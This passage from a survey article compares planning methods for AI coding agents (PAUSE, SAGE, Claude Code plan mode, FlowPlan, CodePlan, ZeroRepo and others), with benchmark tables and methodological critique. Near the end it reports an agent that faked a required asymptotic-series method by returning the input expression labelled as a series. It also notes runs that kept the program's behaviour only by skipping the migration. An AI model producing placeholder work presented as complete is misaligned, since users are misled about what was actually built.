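These missing plans help explain why the gain was 6.0 points in Pi, compared with 14.8 in SWE-agent and 16.8 in OpenHands. If PAUSE made no difference to runs that received no plan, the 30 extra issues in Pi came from the 260 runs that did receive one, a gain of 11.5 points. The same calculation gives 15.9 points for SWE-agent, so missing plans would account for about half of the difference between the two agents' gains. Thupakula warns against judging a plan's effect from any single pair of runs, because the runs with and without PAUSE were separate and could have diverged before the plan arrived.

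In one recorded Pi run, a source file changed before the planner had written anything. Such cases are hard to find because the records contain commands and final patches but no copies of the files at each step. Thupakula therefore ran small local models under several versions of the trigger and checked every Python file before and after each action. The plan came before the first change in all 51 runs that changed a file. But the other 357 runs changed nothing, and every first change was made through the editor, so the runs didn't test first changes made through the shell. They also weren't designed to test whether the plans led to better repairs.

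### A plan drawn from a complete first attempt

Hayashi and colleagues' method, SAGE, intervenes later than PAUSE does, after the agent has made a full attempt at the issue, including a patch. A planner then reads the record of that attempt, criticises it and writes a new plan. The agent starts again from the original code with the critique and the plan in its prompt. The planner doesn't see the hidden tests or learn whether the first attempt succeeded.

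SAGE raised scores on Verified for all six models tested in mini-SWE-agent, with each model planning for itself. The gains ranged from 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.8 for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which went from 66.6% to 71.4%. These models were much stronger than Qwen3-coder, and each had the results of a whole attempt to learn from. Either difference could explain why their own plans helped when Qwen3-coder's did not.

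SAGE takes two attempts, so the fair comparison is with two attempts and no plan. For GPT-5 mini, Hayashi and colleagues provide it.

| Method, GPT-5 mini | Verified, resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.6 |
| Reflection after every step | 56.0 |
| A second attempt with feedback, if the agent doubts its first | 58.2 |
| Two independent attempts, a model picks one | 59.2 |
| SAGE | 61.8 |
| Two independent attempts, always picking the right one | 64.8 |

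SAGE resolved 13 more issues than making two independent attempts and having a model choose between them, so the extra attempt doesn't explain all of SAGE's gain. Using a perfect judge to choose between the attempts would have resolved more issues than SAGE did, but agents don't have such a judge.

Of the 500 issues, 34 went from failure to success with SAGE and 17 went from success to failure, a statistically significant difference (McNemar's statistic 5.7). A second attempt without a plan would solve a similar number of the failed issues, since two attempts by GPT-5 mini together solved 31 more issues than one. It would presumably also lose about 30 that the first attempt had solved. If so, SAGE's advantage comes more from preserving earlier successes than from fixing new bugs. This is plausible because a plan drawn from a successful attempt can describe the fix that worked.

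Changing which model wrote the plan had effects as large as adding a plan. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0% without a plan, 64.0% with its own and 68.8% with GPT-5's. GPT-5 did worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans (68.2%) than with its own (71.4%), even though Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 when neither had a plan. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that models are biased when they review their own work. Their results fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-5 wrote the best plans for every model, including itself.

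SAGE did less well when Liu and colleagues tested it on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They paired each executor with a stronger planner, GPT-5.2-Codex for the first two and MiniMax-M3 for the third, and used the same pairs for LivePlan.

| Executor | Standard SWE-agent (%) | SAGE (%) | LivePlan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.2 | 28.4 |
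| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.0 |

Two of the three executors did worse when given a stronger model's plan. Liu and colleagues read the runs and found that the plans were often very specific, down to line numbers and code snippets, and often wrong. On one issue, which SWE-agent had resolved without help, the plan put a class in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and stopped without writing a patch.

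LivePlan's developers had an interest in the outcome, but the failure they describe is plausible. A weak executor can't easily distinguish invented details from real ones in a confidently worded plan. LivePlan's advisor suggests only the next step and gets the result before advising again, so a mistake does less harm. Even so, PAUSE's single plan did at least as well as LivePlan on Verified and Multilingual. The PAUSE planner receives the files and outputs that the executor has just collected, which may keep its plans closer to the real code.

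### Reference plans and what agents' own plans contain

None of these experiments gave agents a plan known to be correct. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) provides plans that could be used for such a test, built from the developers' accepted patches for 163 tasks in Python and Java projects. A coding agent followed each step, and if its code was not equivalent to the matching part of the patch, another agent revised the step.

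The agents under test did not receive the plans, which were used for grading. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, each with six recent models, attempted the tasks in the usual way and resolved 31.5% on average. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each failed run with the references and identified the earliest stage at which the run went wrong. Depending on the agent and model, 24.5 to 46.0% of all runs failed because the agent missed a requirement not stated in the issue, 5.5 to 17.8% because of a faulty plan, and 7.4 to 37.4% because of faulty code.

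By this count, planning was the least common of the three causes for most combinations. A run that misses a requirement and also plans badly counts only under requirements, so the method is biased towards that stage. But the count still points to a weakness of upfront plans for bug repair. If the issue omits the requirement that a fix leave other file formats alone, a planner that reads only the issue will probably omit it too.

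Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of each reference plan appeared somewhere in the agent's run.

| Agent | Location of the change (%) | Approach (%) | Constraints and validation (%) | Tasks resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7 | 64.5 | 41.6 | 32.8 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 28.5 |
| OpenCode | 43.8 | 31.1 | 24.8 | 33.0 |

All three agents were better at identifying where to make a change than at stating what the change must not break or how to check it. OpenCode covered the least of the reference plans and Claude Code the most, yet OpenCode resolved as many tasks as Claude Code. The coverage measure depends on what an agent writes or visibly does, so OpenCode may have worked out as much as Claude Code but written less of it down.

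## Plan mode in Claude Code on feature requests

A request for a feature, such as a theme system, leaves most of the design to the agent, whereas a bug report at least identifies something that should stop happening. The agent therefore has more to decide when planning a feature, and the user has more reason to check the plan before the code changes. Several commercial agents have a plan mode for this purpose.

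### What plan mode does

In Claude Code, the read-only phase ends when the agent presents its plan. The user can then approve the plan, ask for changes, or rewrite it in a text editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. After approval, the agent normally carries out the plan in the same session, with everything it read still in context, but an optional setting lets the user clear that context first. Plan mode in Google's Gemini CLI also asks the user questions before it proposes anything, as Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) explain in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*.

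In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) examined the December 2025 version and found that it consisted of an ordinary text file, a short extra prompt and recurring reminders not to edit. The prompt instructed the model to understand the request, design an approach, review it against the user's intentions and write the final plan. The agent still had the editing tool and used it to write the plan file. Ronacher concluded that a user could get similar behaviour by typing a similar prompt, but without the approval screen. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has allowed it to bypass permission checks.

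Anthropic's training course *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* recommends that engineers begin sessions in plan mode and correct the plan before the agent writes code. To be a good default, plan mode has to be worth the extra step on ordinary tasks as well as on unusually difficult ones.

### Twenty-two tasks in three modes

The most direct test is *is plan mode worth it?*, from the cloud-computing company Runpod Labs. It used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on 22 tasks, with five runs per mode. Fifteen tasks used well-known projects such as vLLM, Bun and llama.cpp, and seven used generic code. Nineteen tasks involved building something new, and the other three were a bug fix, a refactoring and a speed-up.

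In one-shot mode, the agent received the task and started work. In "plan+resume", it first planned with read-only tools, then continued in the same session with full permissions. In "plan+clear", it saved the plan to a file, then read the file in a new session and did the work with no other memory of the planning.

These averages and totals come from the task-by-task results and count each task once.

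| Mode | Mean score | Total cost | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 86.9 | $26.22 | 6.3 minutes |
| Plan+resume | 86.9 | $58.05 | 10.2 minutes |
| Plan+clear | 86.8 | $58.39 | 12.3 minutes |

Planning more than doubled the cost but didn't change the average score. Treating the 22 tasks as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +3 points for the effect of plan+resume. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a small one. Claude Code scored 100 on four of the tasks in every mode, so planning couldn't have raised those scores.

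The fresh session did as well as the one that kept its context, and the one-shot agent scored the same without a plan file. The plan file may have held everything the fresh session needed, but the session might also have managed without it.

Planning raised the cost of a new transformers.js feature from $0.67 to about $3.06, and of a new Bun interface from $3.01 to $4.78 with plan+resume. These costs include the investigation done in plan mode. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, a plan cost about five cents because the planner read a transcript of an investigation that the executor had already done.

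### Gains on the hardest tasks

The equal averages hide some large changes in both directions.

| Task | One-shot | Plan+resume | Plan+clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI, rate limiting | 41 | 59 | 50 |
| llama.cpp, chat template | 56 | 66 | 64 |
| diffusers, noise scheduler | 62 | 68 | 68 |
| Prisma, client generator | 83 | 93 | 95 |
| vLLM, sampling strategy | 91 | 83 | 86 |
| ui, stepper component | 95 | 90 | 78 |
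| Bun, INI interface | 95 | 86 | 95 |
| transformers.js, image-text pipeline | 99 | 92 | 93 |

The three tasks with the lowest one-shot scores all improved with a plan, while several tasks with high scores got worse. Plans may help with hard tasks and get in the way on easy ones, but these results aren't enough to conclude that.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Scores depend partly on luck as well as on task difficulty, so the lowest scores in a set of runs tend to reflect some bad luck and the highest some good luck. If the agent just reran every task, the low scores would tend to rise and the high ones to fall. A task that scored 99 also has almost no room to improve.

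Luck probably explains only part of the gain on the three lowest tasks, though, because the same three also scored lowest in both planning modes. Selecting tasks by their plan+clear scores, which bad luck in the one-shot runs can't affect, therefore gives the same three, and on these plan+resume still beat one-shot by an average of 11.3 points. But three tasks is a small sample, and FastAPI's gain was twice as large in one planning mode as in the other. The next five tasks, with one-shot scores from 75 to 83, averaged 80.4 without a plan and 80.0 and 81.6 in the two planning modes, so there is no steady trend towards larger gains on harder tasks.

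Runpod Labs doesn't explain on its results page how it scored the work or how the work was divided between Sonnet and Opus. The scores look like partial credit, which could come from tests, a checklist or a model acting as judge. The scoring method matters for feature requests because a plan might lead to a design that is easier to extend, and tests of present behaviour wouldn't measure that. Nobody reviewed the plans, so the experiment left out the step that plan mode was built around.

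A smaller test on bug fixing gave a similar result. In *Planman*, Pavlov ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 once per condition on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 35 tasks both with and without plan mode, at $0.70 per task with it and $0.54 without.

Pavlov was testing a plugin that makes Claude criticize its own plan and revise it before starting work. With the plugin, the agent resolved 37 of the 50 tasks. On all 500 tasks, it resolved 374 with the plugin and 300 without it, but 60 of the 74 extra successes came from 78 tasks on which the agent without the plugin produced no patch at all. With the plugin, the agent resolved about the same share of those 78 as of the rest, so they weren't especially hard, and the missing patches may be due to a technical fault. On the 422 tasks where both produced a patch, the agent resolved 32 only with the plugin and 18 only without it, a difference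 that falls just short of significance (p = 0.065).

### A plan that saves tokens

*FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used plans to reduce the number of tokens that Claude Code uses on a repair. Each model call replays the conversation so far, so later calls in a long run use more tokens.

FlowPlan gives the agent a graph of the function it suspects. A control-flow graph shows the order in which parts of the function can run, including branches and loops. A data-flow graph shows where each value comes from and which later lines use it. The agent marks the part of the graph it thinks is at fault and records the change it intends to make, such as adding a condition. After the edit, the system rebuilds the graph and compares the actual change with the planned one. If they match and the agent hasn't modified any functions outside the plan, the instructions tell it to stop. The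 agent keeps its usual tools and can ignore the procedure.

In one case, a Django function used a database row without checking that the database had returned one. The agent planned to add a check there, added it, confirmed that the new graph matched the plan and stopped. It used 10 model calls and 0.19 million tokens. The ordinary agent also fixed the bug, but used 45 calls and 2.32 million tokens.

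Sepidband and colleagues ran each method once on 158 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 218 from SWE-bench Verified and 169 from SecBench, a set of security bugs in C and C++. They also tried a much simpler way to save tokens by forbidding the agent to run any code. In the table, paired figures are for control-flow and data-flow graphs, and token use is shown as a multiple of the ordinary agent's.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary agent, resolved (%) | FlowPlan, resolved (%) | FlowPlan, tokens | No code execution, resolved (%) | No code execution, tokens |
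|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 46.8 / 46.2 | 0.47 / 0.46 | 48.1 | 0.81 |
| Pro, Sonnet 5 | 52.5 | 56.3 / 57.0 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 50.6 | 0.79 |
| Verified, Haiku 4.5 | 61.0 | 58.7 / 56.4 | 0.32 / 0.35 | 57.3 | 0.71 |
| Verified, Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 70.6 / 73.4 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 75.2 | 0.56 |
| SecBench, Haiku 4.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 / 29.6 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 31.4 | 0.68 |
| SecBench, Sonnet 5 | 37.9 | 42.0 / 39.6 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 39.1 | 0.81 |

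None of these differences in resolution rate is significant, though single runs on samples of this size could miss a real change of several points. The token savings are significant in every case except FlowPlan with Sonnet 5 on SecBench.

With Haiku, about three quarters of FlowPlan's savings on the two SWE-bench sets came after the first edit. After that edit, the ordinary agent made about 31 more calls to reread files, inspect its changes and run tests, while FlowPlan with control-flow graphs made 18 on Pro and 12 on Verified. The plan may have saved tokens mainly by giving the agent a reason to stop. Sepidband and colleagues found that the two kinds of graph performed about equally well, but they didn't remove the plan or the final check to see which mattered. An instruction to stop after one round of checks would have been a useful control.

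The final check also can't detect a bad plan. Across all the Haiku sessions, 91% of edits matched the agent's own plan, but only 39% of plans matched the developers' fix, and another 21% partly matched it. Some of the other plans were valid alternatives. Surprisingly, doing so much less testing caused no measurable harm, and the agents that couldn't run code at all did about as well. On these bugs, much of the execution feedback that the ordinary agent got seems to have been redundant.

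FlowPlan can use fewer tokens and still cost more. At least 96% of the ordinary agent's tokens were cached text, which is cheap to read again, while FlowPlan adds new text to the cache. Suppose reading a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh input token, writing one to the cache 1.25 times as much, and an output token five times as much, roughly Anthropic's usual ratios. FlowPlan with control-flow graphs would then cut the cost of running Haiku by about half on Verified and a third on Pro, but raise it by about 16% on SecBench, even though it used 32% fewer tokens there.

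### When a person corrects the plan

Plan mode might be most useful when it lets a user see that the agent has misunderstood the request. An automatic test with a fixed task description can't measure this, because no user reads the plan. Zhou and colleagues found that missed requirements were the most common cause of failure, and they counted an average of 4.5 relevant points per task that the original request left implicit. A user reading a plan could supply some of these points, but the agents in their study worked alone.

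There seems to be no published controlled experiment in which people correct an agent's plan before it starts work. The nearest substitute is *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), in which a model that knows what the user wants chooses the plan. *CodeTaste* tests agents on 100 large refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. In three conditions, the agent got only a short hint about the area to improve, averaging 38 characters. It either started work directly, wrote a plan for a fresh agent to carry out, or wrote several plans from which the informed model picked one. In a fourth condition, the agent got a full description of the refactoring.

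A patch scored zero if it broke the project's tests. Otherwise, its score was the percentage of rules it satisfied from a list describing the developers' actual change.

| Model | No plan | Own plan | Plan picked by judge | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 20.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 7.2 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 34.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 32.1 |
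| MiniMax M2.7 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 10.7 |

Planning nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score, mostly because the agent changed more code. Its average patch grew from 632 changed lines to 1,672, while the share of those lines that matched the rules stayed about the same (16.7% without a plan and 15.0% with one). The judge's choice raised the score further, but closed only about a tenth of the remaining gap to the score with the full description. The other four models gained little or nothing from the judge.

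This judge could only pick a plan, while a person could also add what was missing from it. But the judge knew exactly what result was wanted, which a user often works out along the way.

Other experiments suggest that finding out what the user wants does help, whether or not it happens through a plan. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol built better software from a written requirements document than from the original request on all three benchmarks, and better still when the document had gone through a round of clarifying questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tested nine models on freelance jobs with incomplete briefs. Asking questions recovered some, but not all, of the performance the agents lost by not having the full requirements.

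Many experienced developers don't leave the plan to the agent. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 at work. Of the 11 building new features, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft and one had the agent polish their own plan. In a later survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. These findings show where developers want control, but not whether reviewing a plan produces better software than spending the same time on a more detailed request or on the first version of the code.

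## Repository-wide changes that follow dependencies

Some changes to a codebase force others. When a method starts returning a new type, the code that uses the result has to change too, and those edits can force further ones. Finding the affected code is called change-impact analysis. It matters in refactoring and in migrations, which move a project to a new library, framework or language. A planner has an unusual advantage in this work because the code's calls, imports and class hierarchies already show much of what the planner needs to predict. A loop that reacts to errors also has an advantage because a compiler often lists the broken places without the agent having to search for them, as with the renamed Java function and its forty callers.

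### How CodePlan works

*CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023) reports an early direct comparison of the two approaches. Its system starts from seed edits, the changes the user asked for, and works out the derived edits that follow from them.

Before it changes anything, CodePlan builds a dependency graph of the project. The nodes are blocks of code such as methods, classes, fields and import statements. The links record which method calls which, which class inherits from which, and where the code creates objects or uses fields. CodePlan also keeps a plan graph, which at first contains only the seed edits, marked as pending. It then repeats five steps:

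1. Take a pending edit and extract the block to change, with an outline of the class around it.
2. Collect related code and the earlier edits that led to this one.
3. Ask the language model for the new code. The model can answer that no change is needed.
4. Merge the new code into the project, classify what changed and update the dependency graph.
5. Look up which blocks this kind of change may affect, and add them to the plan graph as pending edits.

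When nothing is pending, CodePlan does a final check by building C# projects or running the type checker Pyright on Python ones. Any errors become the seed edits for another round.

The rules in step five depend on the kind of change. Changing a method's signature affects its callers and the matching methods in parent and child classes. Changing a method's body affects its callers only if the change alters an object they can also access. Adding a field to a class affects its constructor (the code that sets up each new object) and its parent and child classes.

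CodePlan therefore has no fixed upfront plan. It builds most of its plan after editing begins, using program analysis to choose where to look next. It replans after every edit, usually without compiling or running anything.

### A new field that forces a new constructor

One task was to move a C# project's tests from the NUnit testing framework to xUnit. The new code had to print messages through a helper object instead of Console.WriteLine, so the model added a field called _output to the Subscriber class to hold the helper.

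CodePlan classified this edit as a new field and marked the constructor as affected. The model then changed the constructor to accept a helper and store it in the field. This changed the constructor's signature, so CodePlan marked the code that creates Subscriber objects, and the model updated that code too.

A loop driven by build errors made only the first of these edits. C# code still compiles when nothing fills a field, so the build reported no error at the constructor, and the loop never reached the code beyond it. Running the migrated tests would have exposed the empty field, because a C# program fails when it calls a method through one, but the loop only built the project.

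### Results against repair loops

CodePlan and the repair loops both used GPT-4-32k with the same seed edits, and both gave the model related code and the history of earlier edits. The difference was that CodePlan chose the next place to edit using its dependency rules, while the repair loops used the location of each build or type error.

The system had to replace a logging framework in two private C# projects and change the testing framework in a public one. Each of the three Python tasks began with one or two edits that developers had made in a public project, and the system had to find the follow-up edits. A project passed only if it satisfied the build or type checker and contained the right edits, judged against the developers' version.

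| Task | Blocks to change, including seed edits | Missed by CodePlan | Missed by the repair loop | Passed, CodePlan / repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# logging, project 1 | 151 | 0 | 69 | Yes / no |
| C# logging, project 2 | 438 | 0 | 101 | Yes / no |
| C# testing framework | 58 | 0 | 6 | Yes / no |
| Python, task 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 | No / no |
| Python, task 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | Yes / no |
| Python, task 3 | 11 | 0 | 10 | Yes / no |

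Five projects passed with CodePlan, and none passed with the repair loops. On the two logging projects, CodePlan needed a second round to clear 4 and 6 build errors caused by faulty edits. The repair loop left 46, 68 and 8 build errors in the three C# tasks.

Some of the C# errors pointed to the wrong place. If a seed edit changes a method that overrides one in a parent class, the compiler reports the mismatch at the edited method, though the parent class needs to change. A model that repairs the reported line may undo the change the user asked for. A compiler can also hide later errors until someone fixes the earlier ones.

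On the second and third Python tasks, Pyright reported no errors, so the loop made no derived edits. In the second, developers added an optional filename argument to a function that had always loaded a file called all_in_one.pt. Existing calls remained valid but didn't pass that name. In the third, developers changed a function to read an extra entry from a dictionary its callers pass in. Pyright didn't flag callers that left the entry out, though those calls would crash at runtime.

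Tests that reached these calls could have revealed both problems. The comparison therefore shows that following dependencies finds more than relying on build and type errors, but it doesn't test planning against the fuller execution feedback that a current agent gets. Even a stricter static check helped on the first Python task, where the repair loop with Pyright's strict mode missed two blocks, the same number as CodePlan.

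The planner also had an advantage when GPT-4 was replaced with Coeditor, a less capable model trained to make code edits. On the three Python tasks, CodePlan missed 2, 1 and 1 blocks, while the ordinary repair loop missed 5, 3 and 10.

The paper's one ablation kept the planner but removed the related code and edit history from the prompts. Without this context, CodePlan missed 39 blocks in the first round on the first logging project and still missed 30 after the third. Over those rounds, unnecessary edits rose from 4 to 54 and build errors from 34 to 69. When the prompts didn't show why a change was needed, giving the model more error messages made the results worse.

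Six projects are a small sample, and the repair loops were much weaker than a current coding agent. They gave the model an error and some context, but the model couldn't search the project for callers. Bairi and colleagues also identified the seed edits by hand from the developers' finished changes, so people had already done part of the planning.

### Predicting the affected code in advance

CodePlan only has to find the blocks one step away from the latest edit. A complete upfront plan would have to list all the affected code before the first edit, which is much harder. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) tested how well tools can identify affected code, using bug fixes from 22 Java projects. They labelled 1,931 changed methods, fields and classes as part of the fix, a consequence of it, or unrelated. Each tool received the bug report and the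 seed changes and had to list the consequences.

Their best system made a first list with static analysis (examining code without running it), then had three agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash refine it. It reached an F1 score of 33.3%, or 29.1% when names had to match in full. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of listed items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that are listed.

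GPT-5 did far worse in an earlier experiment, with a median F1 of 0.0%. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025) describes a basic set-up in which the model got only a link to the old code and the names of the seed changes, so the result is a poor guide to what an agent could do after reading the files.

CodePlan's near-perfect results are consistent with these low scores. A logging migration spreads mainly along calls and constructors, whereas a bug fix may affect code that isn't linked to it in these ways. CodePlan could also mark too many blocks without much harm, because the model could leave them unedited. A written list of everything a change will affect has no such correction, and at this level of accuracy it would usually contain at least one error.

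### Current agents and missed call sites

Current agents that can search a project and run its tests still leave changes unfinished. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on 203 upgrades of third-party libraries that required changes to the project's own code. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 upgrades (49.3%). Agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others.

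*SWE Atlas* (2026) found the same weakness in refactoring, where even the best model missed call sites on a meaningful share of tasks. Success rates fell as the required change grew, but rose slightly for changes of more than 571 lines. Many of these tasks were mass renames, which need little foresight.

A workflow plan may reduce these omissions. Luo and colleagues told the agent to read the library's migration guide, update affected code throughout the project and test the result. The two best configurations completed about 15 and 6 more of the 203 upgrades, relative gains of 15.0% and 6.1%. The researchers designed the instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on new upgrades could be smaller. They also gave all three instructions together, including one to get more execution feedback, so the gain may not come from planning alone.

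*RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tested refactoring agents, varying the instructions and the tools separately. The main experiment used Qwen3.6-flash on 100 Python refactorings, each affecting 2 to 31 files. The fullest instructions said what to change, where and how, so they amounted to a task plan written by someone who knew the answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

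| Tools | What, where and how | What and where | What only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search and shell | 71 | 59 | 44 |
| With automatic error reports | 73 | 64 | 48 |
| With structural code search | 86 | 74 | 56 |

Error reports like those a code editor displays added only 2 to 5 points. Instructions on how to make the change added 9 to 12 points, and structural search added 12 to 15 over the plain tools. The search index divided the code into complete units, such as functions. When the index cut the code at arbitrary points instead, the scores fell to 57, 44 and 31, lower than with no index.

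Each condition ran once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The grading tests check the code's structure without running it, so they favour an agent that finds every place to edit but can't detect whether its edits break the program's behaviour.

Information about dependencies helped much less when agents had to locate bugs. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested adding comments to each file that listed what calls what and which classes inherit from which. With these comments, Codex, which otherwise relied on text search, had all the right functions among its top five guesses 2.2 percentage points more often, and variation between runs roughly halved. In a separate comparison, an agent built around a dependency graph had all the right functions among its top five guesses on only 59.5% of issues, compared with 83.2% for Codex with text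 search alone.

Fixing a bug often requires finding one place in the code, which a good text search can do, while refactoring requires finding every place that must change. This difference could explain why structural information helped more in Ben Amor and colleagues' experiment, although their model was also weaker.

### A plan that chooses what to read

A plan can also guide a model to useful code before it starts coding. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) presents CrossCoder, which writes single functions for existing projects. The model first sees an outline of the code available in the project and its libraries, then writes a plan naming the parts it expects to use. CrossCoder retrieves those parts, adds similar code and follows dependency links to related code. The model then writes the function.

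The ablation removed plan-guided retrieval and kept the rest. The table gives Pass@1 in percent on two benchmarks.

| Model | RepoExec, full system | RepoExec, no planning | Change | DevEval, full system | DevEval, no planning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.55 | 40.90 | −2.65 | 30.28 | 29.60 | −0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.48 | 43.61 | −2.87 | 41.67 | 39.93 | −1.74 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.62 | 50.18 | −0.44 | 43.93 | 43.03 | −0.90 |

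Planning helped in all six comparisons, but by less than three points in each. On RepoExec, Kimi-K2.5 lost 0.91 points without library code, which was more than it lost without planning.

Good retrieval was unusually valuable in this set-up because prompts could contain at most 4,096 tokens, which left little room for irrelevant code, and the model could not run its function and fix it. An agent that can open more files when needed would probably gain less from this kind of plan.

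### Large refactorings and translations

A migration must change every affected place in the code and keep the program working. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) gave agents between 6 and 30 hours for each of 20 whole-project migrations. In 252 runs the agent completed the migration but broke the program's behaviour, while in 30 it preserved the behaviour by skipping the migration.

Planning can make breakage more likely. In the *CodeTaste* experiment where agents got only a short hint about what to refactor, Thillen and colleagues also recorded how often the project's tests still passed. With a plan, GPT-5.2's pass rate stayed at 87%, but the other four models' rates fell by 8 to 23 points. Two of these models, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote patches more than twice as large when they planned, which gave them more opportunities to break something. Larger patches can't be the whole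 explanation, because Qwen3 Coder's pass rate fell the most and its patches got smaller.

Translation into another language requires more coordination, because names and types must match across modules. In *ReCodeAgent* (2026), a planning agent lists everything to translate, matches each old name to a new one, and creates a skeleton of the new project with empty functions. It then orders the work so that each module comes after the ones it depends on. ReCodeAgent translated 100 C projects into Rust with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 89 of the translations compiled, compared with 41 for SWE-agent with the same model. In one project, SWE-agent's code called the same function with an integer in some places and a character in others, which Rust rejects. ReCodeAgent also tests and repairs its translations over up to five rounds, so the plan may explain only part of the difference.

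A newer system, CodeMeepo, divides a translation into milestones and at each one reruns the tests from all earlier milestones. Habibi, Wu and colleagues (*CodeMeepo*, 2026) compared it with their own version of ReCodeAgent and with simpler methods, all using Claude Sonnet 5. The hardest task was to translate into Rust a 15,554-line Python program that manages optical modules in network switches. CodeMeepo's translation passed all 105 tests, ReCodeAgent's passed 53 and a single Copilot agent's passed 27. Two repair loops, which started from a separate translation of each module, produced nothing that could be tested.

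These results don't isolate the effect of the plan. CodeMeepo allowed up to six attempts at each milestone and required the agents to respond to the test results. The single agent could run the same tests but wasn't required to continue until they passed, and on some other subjects it stopped with code that didn't compile. A useful control would send that agent back to work after each failed test run, without giving it milestones.

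CodeMeepo's plan was also incomplete. It scheduled the network program's 37 modules over thirteen milestones, but four behaviours of the original program were still missing after the last one, and no test covered them. A separate agent found them by comparing the finished translation with the original code, and CodeMeepo added a milestone for each. This check is possible in a translation because the original program serves as a full specification, which a project written from scratch doesn't have.

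The value of coordination depended on how closely the modules were connected. In a Java library for reading command-line options, translating each module separately led to 271 failed tests, 243 of them caused by a single naming mismatch. In a file-upload library with more modules but the flattest dependency graph of the Java projects, the methods' scores differed by at most one test.

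## Building a whole repository from a description

An agent that builds a project from scratch has no existing code to search and, at first, nothing to run. If the request is for a machine-learning library, the agent has to decide what the library should contain, how to divide it into files and what each part passes to the next. Execution feedback helps little with the first decision, because nobody writes a test for a feature they didn't think of. Upfront planning should be most likely to help on tasks like this.

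Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *RPG* that prose plans are too vague for whole repositories and replaced them with a Repository Planning Graph. Their system, ZeroRepo, writes the graph first and then the code. Like CodePlan, it follows dependencies, but it has to define them itself because no code exists yet.

### How ZeroRepo plans and builds

ZeroRepo starts by choosing features, drawing on the EpiCoder Feature Tree, a catalogue of software capabilities which has 1.5 million entries according to the paper. In each of 30 rounds, it retrieves the entries closest to the project description and samples others from branches it hasn't visited. A language model keeps the ones that fit and proposes any that are missing. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, the final list averaged about 1,100 features per project.

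The model then groups the features into modules by purpose. For instance, a score for how well an algorithm clusters data goes into an evaluation module with the other metrics, not with the clustering algorithms. Each module gets a folder, and related features within it share a file.

Next, the model specifies the data that pass between modules. A data-loading module might send an array of training data to the algorithms, which pass their results to evaluation. Every module must have at least one such connection, and the connections can't form a loop. ZeroRepo can therefore order the work so that each part comes after the parts it relies on.

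In the last planning step, the model writes the interfaces, which are functions and classes with a name, inputs, outputs and a description but no working code. For the machine-learning project, it wrote a single PolynomialRegressor class to cover five planned features, including quadratic and cubic regression with and without regularization. The degree and regularization strength became settings of that class.

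ZeroRepo writes working code only after it has finished the plan. It goes through the interfaces in dependency order, writes tests from each description, fills in the code and runs the tests, with up to eight rounds of debugging per function. When a test fails, ZeroRepo takes a vote across five model responses on whether the code or the test is at fault. It also tests connected modules together and reruns old tests after a change. The plan controls this process, but the agent also gets a lot of feedback from running the tests.

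An agent given a plan this detailed can still write placeholder code. In one published log, the plan for a symbolic mathematics library called for a method that expands an expression into an asymptotic series. The agent decided to "simulate" the expansion with a method that would check the inputs and return the original expression, labeled as an asymptotic series.

### What RepoCraft measures

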